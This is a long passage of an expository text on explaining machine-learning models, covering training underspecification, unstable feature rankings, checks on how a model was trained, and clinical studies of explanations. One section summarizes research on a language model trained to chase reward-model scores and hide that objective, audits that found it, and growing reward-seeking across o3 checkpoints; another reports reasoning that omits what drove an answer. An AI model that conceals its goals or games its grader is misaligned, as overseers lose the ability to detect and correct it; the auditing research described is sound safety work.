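| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0 |

If the committee receives the model in the last row, a faithful explanation will attribute the extra risk to being confined to bed, which makes medical sense. The committee might conclude that the developers' process avoids shortcuts, but the next retraining could produce the model in the first row. More records from hospital 1 would not prevent this, because no patient there has one feature without the other.

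*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out accuracy. It distinguishes this from a fault in the data that every run will learn. The original example model has a fault of that kind. Its data don't record who is confined to bed, so every run on enough of hospital 1's patients gives the scanner a weight of about 0.50. A committee that saw the same explanation from every seed would therefore know that the process was consistent, but not whether it was sound.

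To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only, or almost only, in their random seeds, and tested them on unfamiliar or altered data. One set of 15 models, with five seeds for each of three types of network, predicted acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients. Their scores on ordinary test data ranged only from 34.59 to 36.61.

Most patients in these hospitals have routine blood tests in the morning, while doctors order extra tests at other times for patients who need closer monitoring. The timing and choice of tests can therefore reveal that a doctor is worried. D'Amour and colleagues moved patients' records to other times of day and, in a second version, also removed blood tests not directly relevant to kidney injury. Scores fell and the differences between models grew. The changes affected one network far more than another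 that differed only in its seed, and most of the decisions that changed in one network were about different patients or moments than those that changed in the other. Some effect is legitimate, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contain medical information. But that does not explain why two runs of the same program differ so much.

In another test, ten networks that look for diabetic eye disease differed only in the random start of their last training stage. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test images. This difference remained (p = 0.007) after D'Amour and colleagues allowed for the smaller number of images from the new camera (287, compared with 3,712 in the standard test). The effect was larger in 50 networks that classify everyday photographs. The standard deviation of their accuracy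 was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, and accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not predict which networks would do best on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that such a test describes one trained model, not the method that produced it. To judge the process, the committee would have to ask for several retrained models and test each one. If ten retrained models all pass, up to 26% of runs could still fail, by the same arithmetic as for sampling explanations.

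A better remedy is to add a requirement that the data do not impose. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary data. The developers at hospital 1 could likewise remove S without losing accuracy, as long as they keep B.

### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have three desirable properties at once if some of the features are collinear, which means strongly correlated:

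- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might return.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

"Complete" means something different here than in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, where it concerns the sum of the attributions. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe that theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

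The new proof needs one assumption, the Rashomon property. Its name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For any two features in a correlated group, training must be able to return one model in which the first feature matters more and another in which the second does. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Let the scanner matter more than the bed in model A, and the bed matter more than the scanner in model B.
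2. A complete ranking must put one of them first. Suppose it is the scanner.
3. A stable ranking must then put the scanner first for model B too.
4. A faithful ranking must put the bed first for model B, which is a contradiction. Starting with the bed leads to the same contradiction with model A.

Put this way, the result is almost obvious, because no single order can match two models that disagree. But it means that a better attribution method cannot solve the problem. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, and the core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property.

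How much this matters depends on how often real training has the Rashomon property. Correlation between two features does not by itself make their importance ranking unstable. In a dataset of 569 breast tumors, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their ranking reversed in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. The ranking of two other features, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, reversed in only 2%. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs had an unstable ranking.

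Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each with different seeds. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). By this rule, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. Among datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of the rest.

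One unstable pair is enough to flag a dataset, even if both features rank near the bottom, so datasets with many features are much easier to flag. Some pairs will also be flagged by chance. A pair that reverses in only 5% of models would still reverse in at least three of 20 about 8% of the time, and a large dataset can have hundreds of correlated pairs. Caraker and colleagues call 68% conservative because 20 models will often miss real instability. But they put the chance of detecting it at 60% in one place and 32% in another, and they do not allow for false alarms. The survey is good evidence that the problem is common, but not that 68% of published rankings are wrong.

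Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applicants with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants refused a loan, the main reason given would have depended on which model the lender used.

### Separating the training from the explainer

Before blaming the training process for such differences, a committee should check that the explanation method did not cause them. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured these two sources of variation separately. They trained one model and explained its predictions five times, each time with a new random reference sample of 100 cases. They then kept the explainer's settings fixed and trained the model with five different seeds.

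Retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explainer on the two small datasets (392 and 988 cases), while the explainer caused more on the two large ones (about 45,000 each). More data makes training vary less, but a reference sample of 100 is just as noisy however large the dataset is. In one case, two explanations of the same confident refusal by the same credit model shared none of their top three features. The average change could look small even when the order of the top features changed, so a committee should compare the rankings as well as the numbers.

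Caraker and colleagues ran a similar check on the tumor data. When they explained one neural network 20 times, 11% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 87% when they explained 20 separately trained networks. The instability therefore came mainly from training, as Hwang and colleagues' results would suggest for such a small dataset.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and data shuffling generally led to larger sets of equally good models than other sources of randomness. Four explanation methods suggested that models with similar accuracy could rely on different features. There was no simple relationship between the number of good models, how much their predictions disagreed and how much their explanations disagreed.

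### How many models to retrain

Caraker and colleagues propose a test for each pair of correlated features. The developers train M models with different seeds, calculate the difference between the two features' importance in each model, and compute

Z = |d̄| / (s/√M)

where d̄ is the average difference and s is its standard deviation across the models. If Z is below 1.96, the order of the two features is unreliable. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models. If a pair fails, they train at least 25 and average each feature's importance over all of them.

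They also give a formula for the number of models needed to limit the chance that the averaged ranking puts the pair in the wrong order to 5%:

M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ²

Δ is the true gap between the two features' average importance, and σ is the noise, the standard deviation of the difference from one model to the next. Suppose the noise is 0.04 and the gap is 0.01. The squared ratio of noise to gap is then 16, and 2.71 × 16 is 43.4, so the developers need 44 models. If the differences follow a bell curve, the chances are as follows.

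| Models averaged | Chance of the wrong order | Typical Z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | not defined |
| 5 | 29% | 0.56 |
| 25 | 11% | 1.25 |
| 44 | 5% | 1.66 |
| 62 | 2.5% | 1.97 |

The suggested minimum of 25 models would therefore be too few for this pair. Even with 44 models, the pair would usually fail the Z-test, which is stricter than the formula.

A pair that passes the test can still be unstable from one model to the next. Caraker and colleagues state that, apart from a correction for small samples, the order reverses in at most about 2.5% of models when Z is 1.96 or more. Their own formula gives a much higher figure with five models. A Z of 1.96 then means that the gap is 0.88 times the noise, so 19% of single models would have the wrong order. Because Z only shows whether the average order is clear, the committee should count the reversals to find out how often a single model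 departs from it.

The paper's estimates of scale are less well supported than its core theorem because they depend on modeling axioms. One axiom assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model's decision trees use it. In tests on the tumor data, the ratio of importance to use typically varied by 35% for the simplest trees and 66% for deeper ones. Caraker and colleagues advise treating all their numerical bounds, including the ensemble size, as order-of-magnitude estimates.

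For perimeter and area in the tumor data, the formula requires about 120 models. With 25 models, the averaged order was still wrong 30% of the time. No errors were reported with 50, but only 50 models had been trained, so there was probably only one ensemble of that size to test.

If two features are interchangeable, the gap is zero and no number of models can determine their order, so the averaged explanation should show a tie. If half of the runs at hospital 1 gave w = 0.50 and half gave w = 0, the scanner and the bed would have the same average importance, and the committee could correctly conclude that the process cannot distinguish them.

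The committee needs the averaged explanation to judge the training process, but the hospital will use a single model, so the committee also needs that model's own explanation. If that model has w = 0.50, the averaged explanation shows only half of the scanner's effect on the hospital's patients. Caraker and colleagues likewise recommend the single model's own values, with a warning about instability, for finding faults in a model already in use.

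Averaging the predictions instead would not fix the model. If there were equally many runs of each kind, the averaged model would overestimate the risk of patients with portable scans at hospital 2 by 0.25, whereas choosing w = 0 would make every estimate there correct. D'Amour and colleagues also warn about averaging models when some of them generalize badly.

### All the good models at once

Retraining shows only the models that one program tends to return. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) consider every model of a given type whose error is within a small margin of the lowest possible, which they call the Rashomon set. In the bed example, even if no weight may be negative, the scanner's permutation importance ranges across this set from 0 (when w is 0) to 0.0192 (when w is 0.50).

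The Rashomon set can change greatly with small changes in the data. When Donnelly and colleagues resampled a 124-case dataset 500 times, the number of good models ranged from ten to over ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, so some of them did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which made the feature look essential.

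Their method therefore accounts for both kinds of variation:

1. Create a new dataset of the same size by drawing records at random, allowing repeats.
2. Find every good model for that dataset.
3. Calculate the importance of feature j in each model, and the share of models in which it is at most k.
4. Repeat with new datasets and average the shares.

The result is a distribution:

RIDⱼ(k) = average of (good models in which j's importance is at most k) / (all good models)

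With 738 resampled datasets, the estimate for any chosen k is within 0.05 of its limit with 95% confidence. In simulations with known answers, ranges calculated from one dataset contained a feature's true importance in 95% of the cases checked on new datasets. Every competing method failed almost completely for at least one feature.

Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that help predict whether an infected cell has a high level of HIV. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, ranked first, with an importance above zero in 78.4% of the distribution. The range of its importance across good models would have been inconclusive on its own, because it included zero in 96.2% of the resampled datasets. But all the cells came from two donors, and resampling them cannot show whether the gene would matter in anyone else. The result therefore justifies further experiments but not a general conclusion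 about HIV.

The method works only for model types whose good models a program can list or measure, such as small decision trees and linear models. It also tests something different from retraining, because the Rashomon set includes models that the supplier's program might never return. If a feature is important in nearly all good models, the data favor using it. If it is important in only some of them, the committee should ask why the supplier's program chooses one kind of model over the other.

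### One prompt to a language model

Few hospitals could ask a supplier to retrain a large language model 44 times. D'Amour and colleagues did train five copies of an older language model, BERT, which has 340 million parameters, from scratch with different random seeds. They then trained 20 versions of each copy to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, but their scores differed far more on tests designed to catch shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share many words. Some of these differences came from the original five copies and remained after the later training.

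Explaining a single answer from one of those models could not show how the other 99 worked, and may not even show how the same model handles the next question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation, mapped which internal features influenced which others, and tested the map by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

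When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, a plausible account that did not match the computation. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, without claiming that it is the only one or operates everywhere.

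Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning has similar limits as an explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and measured how often a model's reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The paper concludes that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behavior but cannot rule it out.

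Feature attributions may also be better at showing that an influence is present than that it is absent. In a study of GPT-2 Small, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew which part had changed the sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause, attributions identified the affected internal features with a score of 0.792, where guessing gives 0.5. When they deleted the only emotional word, the score was 0.520. They also trained a small network on these features and measured the effects of changing them. Different methods' rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at most 0.28 with the size of those effects and none clearly above zero with their direction. A committee should therefore not conclude that a model does not use something because an attribution omits it.

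### Audits for hidden objectives

An auditor can combine many such methods to look for something that training put into a model. Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when this made its answers worse for users. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers used invented documents to teach the model about the reward models' supposed biases, and also trained it not to reveal its objective.

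Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three had the model's parameters and its training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, testing the model's behavior and examining its internal features with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it did not find the objective.

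The result suggests that access matters, but only one team had restricted access. All the teams also knew there was something to find, which a hospital would not know. Three teams had both the parameters and the data, so their success does not show that the parameters alone would have been enough.

*AuditBench* (2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior and replaced the human teams with an automated auditor. The auditor did best with tools that only required sending prompts to the model, especially when another model wrote a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the auditor. These results weaken the case that access to the parameters always decides whether an audit succeeds, though an automated auditor may use such access less well than experts do.

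The behavior was also easier to find when researchers had trained it into the model with documents that described it than with examples of it. When an auditor finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how the model was trained, which the auditor may not know. Inspecting the finished model does not reveal some planted behaviors at all, and subliminal learning shows that a model can also pick up unwanted traits from data that look harmless.

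### Comparing stages of one training run

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing them can show whether a tendency grew over that time, which examining only the finished model cannot show.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared checkpoints of OpenAI's model o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that a grader scores highly. The researchers taught each checkpoint that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another, then observed which preference it followed. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often.

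All the checkpoints came from the same run, so differences between seeds cannot explain the trend. Relying on a single run is also the study's main limitation, because models in another run might have developed the tendency faster, more slowly or not at all. Teaching the models the two beliefs was an additional intervention, and it may have affected early and late checkpoints differently.

A similar comparison would work for the example model without teaching it anything. Suppose the developers at hospital 1 train it by gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps. Suppose also that they start the weights at zero and measure each feature relative to its average. Each weight then approaches its final value at a rate proportional to its feature's variance. Lactate is common and has a variance of 0.25, while the scanner's variance is only 0.0384.

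| Stage of training | Weight on lactate | Weight on scanner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Lactate at 90% of its final weight | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Scanner at 90% of its final weight | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| End | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The model learns about lactate first and most of the shortcut later. If the supplier shared its checkpoints, the committee would see that later training mostly taught the model to rely on the scanner. It could then ask whether the resulting improvement would carry over to hospital 2.

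### Checking that training happened as described

So far the committee has had to trust the supplier's account of the data, the code and the number of runs. No explanation can confirm that account, because different training histories can lead to the same model. Someone could reproduce the example model exactly by typing in its weights by hand.

The supplier can start by providing a log that identifies the data, the code version, the settings and the seed. The log should cover every run, including those the supplier discarded, because an accurate record of one run would not reveal that the supplier had selected it from many. Suppose one run in ten at hospital 1 yields a model whose explanations happen to leave out the scanner. A supplier that trains 22 models has a 90% chance of getting at least one of these, and could present it as typical.

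An auditor with the data and code can then repeat the run and compare the results, which takes minutes for a small model. Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost, a program for training groups of decision trees, gave the same ranking with all 50 seeds when they turned off its random sampling. Such a process is easy to reproduce, but a change in the records could still alter the ranking. When the researchers fixed the seed and trained on different random selections of 80% of the records, 45 feature pairs were unstable.

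Large networks are harder to reproduce because processors round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. The tiny differences this causes can grow over thousands of training steps. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh solved this for an image network with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The trainer computes at higher precision, rounds the results and records how it rounded the close cases, so that an auditor with a different type of processor can get exactly the same model. But the auditor still has to do about as much computation as a full training run.

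An auditor can use less computation by repeating only part of the training run. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that the trainer save regular checkpoints and the auditor repeat selected stretches between them. Other researchers have since found ways to forge such training records, so a partial check is weaker evidence than repeating the whole run. If patient records are confidential, an independent auditor could do either check on the supplier's computers.

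A cryptographic proof would let the supplier keep the data and the model secret. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the dataset without revealing it. It then proves that running the stated training program on that dataset produced the model. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). For an image network with 10 million parameters, the proof took about 15 minutes to produce for each training step of 16 images and a fraction of a second to check. At that rate, the proof for a single pass through 100,000 X-rays would take 65 days. The network is only slightly larger than the pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues examined, so the method was far from practical for large language models.

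| Check | What it can establish | Main cost or weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log of all runs | What the supplier says it did | The supplier can omit runs |
| Repeating the whole run | That the data and code produce this model | About as much computing as training |
| Repeating parts of the run | That those parts match the record | Researchers have found ways to forge records |
| Cryptographic proof | That a fixed, secret dataset produced this model | 15 minutes per step for a 10-million-parameter network in 2024 |

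None of these checks shows that the data were suitable. A supplier could prove that it trained the example model on hospital 1's records with the stated code, and the model would still overestimate the risk of most patients at hospital 2. A hospital with a limited budget would benefit more from testing a few retrained models on its own patients than from a cryptographic proof of how one model was trained.

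## How explanations change clinicians' reliance on a model

Once hospital 2 starts using a model, its effect on patients depends on what doctors do with its outputs. Regulators see explanations as a safeguard at this stage. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review its reasoning. The hope is that a doctor who sees bad reasons will reject the output.

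### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

Researchers test how explanations change clinicians' reliance on a model by asking clinicians to rate their trust in it, counting how often their final decisions agree with it, or comparing those decisions with a known answer. An explanation can improve one of these measures and worsen another.

Suppose again that the example model raises an alarm at an estimate of 0.35 or more, and that doctors should step up care for anyone whose true risk is that high. At hospital 2, the patients who need more care are the 25% with both high lactate and fast breathing. The model raises an alarm for all of them, but also for another 45% of patients, who have portable scans but not both signs. A doctor who follows every output therefore agrees with the model for all patients but decides correctly for only 55% of them. Another doctor, who overrides every false alarm,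 is right every time even though she agrees with the model for only 55% of patients. Both doctors might give the same rating of their trust in the model, such as four out of five.

Campagner (2026) analyzed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. Clinicians agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time, but how appropriately they relied on it varied. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that even performance on the AI's own task does not always show whether a tool is useful. For example, an alarm might be useful because it sends a doctor to the bedside sooner, even if she then disagrees with it.

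Clinicians also do worse when they reject correct advice. In one pair of studies, clinicians with AI support did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone, because they relied on it too little. This happened even in the second study, where the researchers first showed the clinicians how accurate they and the AI had been.

### What raises stated trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies. In five, explanations increased clinicians' trust, and in three they had no significant effect. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and most measured trust by having clinicians rate their own.

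In one of the ten studies, 223 physicians received X-rays with or without annotations as explanations. The annotations had little effect on trust, so a review of trust has to record "no effect", even though they improved the diagnostic accuracy of physicians who were not radiologists (p = 0.042). Radiologists showed no clear benefit (p = 0.12).

Clinicians do not always name explanations as their main reason for trusting a model. In *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, 41 health professionals answered a questionnaire and ranked clinical validation and bias above explanations as reasons for trust. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians each judged one of three AI scenarios. They rated one scenario clearly lower on explainability, but trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly between the three, though the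 study was too small to detect modest differences. People do not always know what influences them, so a clinician can sincerely rank validation first and still be swayed by a good explanation.

### Accurate and biased models

In a randomized experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan directly measured the decisions of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

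The clinicians diagnosed two cases without AI. They then saw six cases with a model's ratings, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted low bone density. Another biased model associated being overweight with heart failure. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios that this second model's heatmaps highlighted body fat.

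| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Accurate model and heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model and heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps did not undo the harm done by the biased models. Clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better with these models than those who did not, but the interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps might have made matters slightly worse or recovered more than half of the loss. It is also unclear whether they helped with the accurate model, since the intervals for the gains with and without heatmaps overlap widely.

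The fault was visible in the heatmaps. Michigan Engineering shows a case in which the heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Most of the students in the husky and wolf experiment had noticed the snow, but the researchers had asked them what the classifier was using, whereas Jabbour's clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient. The clinicians also worked from written cases and could not examine the patients, so they may have relied on the models more than they would on a ward.

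### Fifty-one studies of medical images

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies published up to November 2025. The table covers only studies that measured the outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
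| Diagnostic performance | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

More trust is good only if the model deserves it, so the first two rows are less encouraging than they look. The second row also counts gains that came from the AI's predictions as effects of explanations. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues give this as an example of a positive effect, though the heatmap added 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. When the heatmaps led neurosurgeons to change a decision, the new answer was wrong 31% of the time.

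About 65% of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and about 60% had a high risk of bias. Only four tested explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians received an accurate model with heatmaps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic but did not change their diagnoses. Another, across three centers, found a significant improvement.

Asking clinicians whether they understand an explanation is not a reliable test either. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six types of AI output, the doctors often understood less than they thought.

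### How an explanation can make a wrong output convincing

A patient at hospital 2 has high lactate, normal breathing and a portable scan. The example model estimates her risk at 0.80, but her true risk is 0.30. LIME faithfully attributes 0.50 to the scanner and 0.20 to lactate. Her doctor can confirm at the bedside that the lactate is high and that the scan was portable, but not that a portable scan should add 0.50. A doctor who goes through the explanation item by item will find every fact correct and may feel that she has checked the estimate.

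Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews with 16 physicians and pharmacists in cancer care. Some skipped the model's explanations because they found them slow, redundant or too complex. Others misunderstood them, or consulted them only to confirm what they already thought. In a later study of 41 practitioners by the same team, clinicians were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations.

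An experiment with 220 physicians in 2022 measured how explanations affect speed as well as accuracy. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool that was wrong in two of them. One group saw a box around the part of the image that supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis to compare with the patient's. The researchers called these local and global explanations, though neither describes how a model behaves over a population.

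When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical X-rays. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference too small to tell the groups apart. Physicians who saw boxes also spent about four seconds less on the advice and sided with it more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how useful physicians found the advice, so they may not have noticed that it influenced them. Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without one.

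Faster agreement improves results when the model is usually right, which explains how a display can raise accuracy without helping anyone to recognize an error. The share of correct decisions is

aA + (1 − a)R

where a is how often the model is right, A is how often people accept its correct advice, and R is how often they reach the right answer when its advice is wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured similar rates for people solving visual puzzles. With explanations written by a language model, A was 84.2% and R was 16.2%. With the model's predicted probabilities instead, A fell to 75.8% and R rose to 37.5%. At these rates, the explanations lead to more correct decisions than the probabilities only if the model is right more than about 72% of the time. If the model is right 55% of the time, like the example model at hospital 2, 54% of decisions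 would be correct with the explanations and 59% with the probabilities. In the experiment, AI predictions raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no clear sign that adding explanations or probabilities raised it further.

### Showing how the model did on similar patients

A display can show how often the model was right for patients like this one, instead of giving reasons for its prediction. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 American adults, who guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000. To group similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the income model would go wrong. Each branch ended in a group, and the display gave the model's accuracy for that group. Participants made 40 scored guesses and learned after each one whether they were right.

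| Information shown | Correct guesses |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. The difference was small, and the researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so the comparison was not randomized. The last two groups also did slightly better than the model alone, which would have scored 80%. People who saw accuracy for similar people scored 2.5 points higher than those who saw only the prediction, but that difference is about one and a half standard errors and could be chance.

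There is better evidence that people used the figures. Behzad and colleagues chose the model's wrong predictions so that half came with a low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing a low accuracy for similar people cut the odds of following wrong advice by 45%, while seeing a high one raised them by 88%. Low confidence scores cut the odds by 39% and high ones raised them by 179%, though the differences between the two displays were not significant.

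*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), written for physicians, reports a study of the same size and design. It describes information about similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The results of Behzad and colleagues support this at most in comparison with confidence scores. When the figure was misleadingly high, people would have done better without it.

For the example model, whether the display helps a doctor depends on how it defines "similar". At hospital 2, the alarm decision is right for 25% of patients with portable scans and for all patients with ordinary scans. A doctor who saw those two figures would know when to ignore the model. If the display grouped patients by lactate instead, it would show 70% for everyone with high lactate. That would include the patient whose estimate is 0.80, even though the model is wrong for every patient with her combination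 of features. Figures from hospital 1 would be even more misleading, because the model makes no such errors there and the display would show 100%.

Narrow groups are also a problem because they contain few patients. If the model was right for all five similar patients, the display would show 100%, but a model that is right only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of getting all five right. Cabitza (2026), in *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI*, proposes showing how often a model was right at nearby confidence scores, along with a second figure that corrects for small numbers of cases. A large gap between the two figures is a sign that there are too few cases to rely on.

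Confidence scores must also be accurate to be useful. In an experiment with 184 people solving logic puzzles, scores that matched the AI's real success rate improved accuracy by 20%, while inaccurate scores improved it by 2% and made people more likely to accept bad advice.

A display can also show the similar cases themselves. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) showed people the images most similar to the one in question, as measured in a network's early layers. This helped them predict whether the network would label the image correctly. There were also signs that it changed how people classified the image themselves, which would be a drawback in a hospital that wants the doctor's independent opinion.

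### Displays that help clinicians to check

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) argue in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* that heatmaps and Shapley values do not let physicians verify a prediction. The evidence on heatmaps mostly supports this. In an experiment that Ud Din and colleagues discuss, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numbers made them less likely to follow wrong advice. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so poor explanation software cannot account for the result.

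Among 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations were harder to understand, had no effect on trust and lowered accuracy.

Only two studies in the review found that a display made clinicians' decisions safer when the AI was wrong, and both displays made clinicians weigh alternatives. One study showed ten clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the AI. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of marking the image, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both groups were small, and the gain in the second study was also small.

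In their review, Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations using examples have the most consistent support. Their strongest evidence is a randomized study of 118 people, who preferred altered images, which showed what would have changed the AI's answer, over LIME and another type of heatmap. But the participants were not medical experts, and the review's results cover understanding, trust and satisfaction, so they provide little evidence about whether a doctor would catch an error.

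For the example model, a display could show how the estimate would change with an ordinary scan. For the patient at 0.80, the doctor would see it fall to 0.30, below the alarm threshold. She could then consider whether the choice of scanner makes the patient any sicker, which she is well placed to judge.

Designers can also slow clinicians down by asking them to confirm a decision before it takes effect, or by showing them a view they may not expect. The team that studied cancer care worked on such designs with eight practitioners after its interviews. These steps take time, and clinicians who skip long explanations may learn to click through a confirmation too.

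### Testing a display before adopting it

A hospital can run its own version of these experiments on past cases with known answers, without risk to patients. It should include a good number of cases that the model gets wrong, especially for reasons the hospital already suspects. At hospital 2, these cases would be patients with portable scans.

1. Assign clinicians at random to work without the model, with its output alone, or with its output and the explanation. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the explanation.
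2. If possible, show each case with correct advice to some clinicians and wrong advice to others. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* gives the lack of this as a limitation. Its wrong advice always came with the same six X-rays, which may simply have been harder to read.
3. Give another group the same output with a false explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases by shuffling which feature went with which contribution, without telling the clinicians. If a false explanation reassures clinicians as much as the real one, they are not using what it says.
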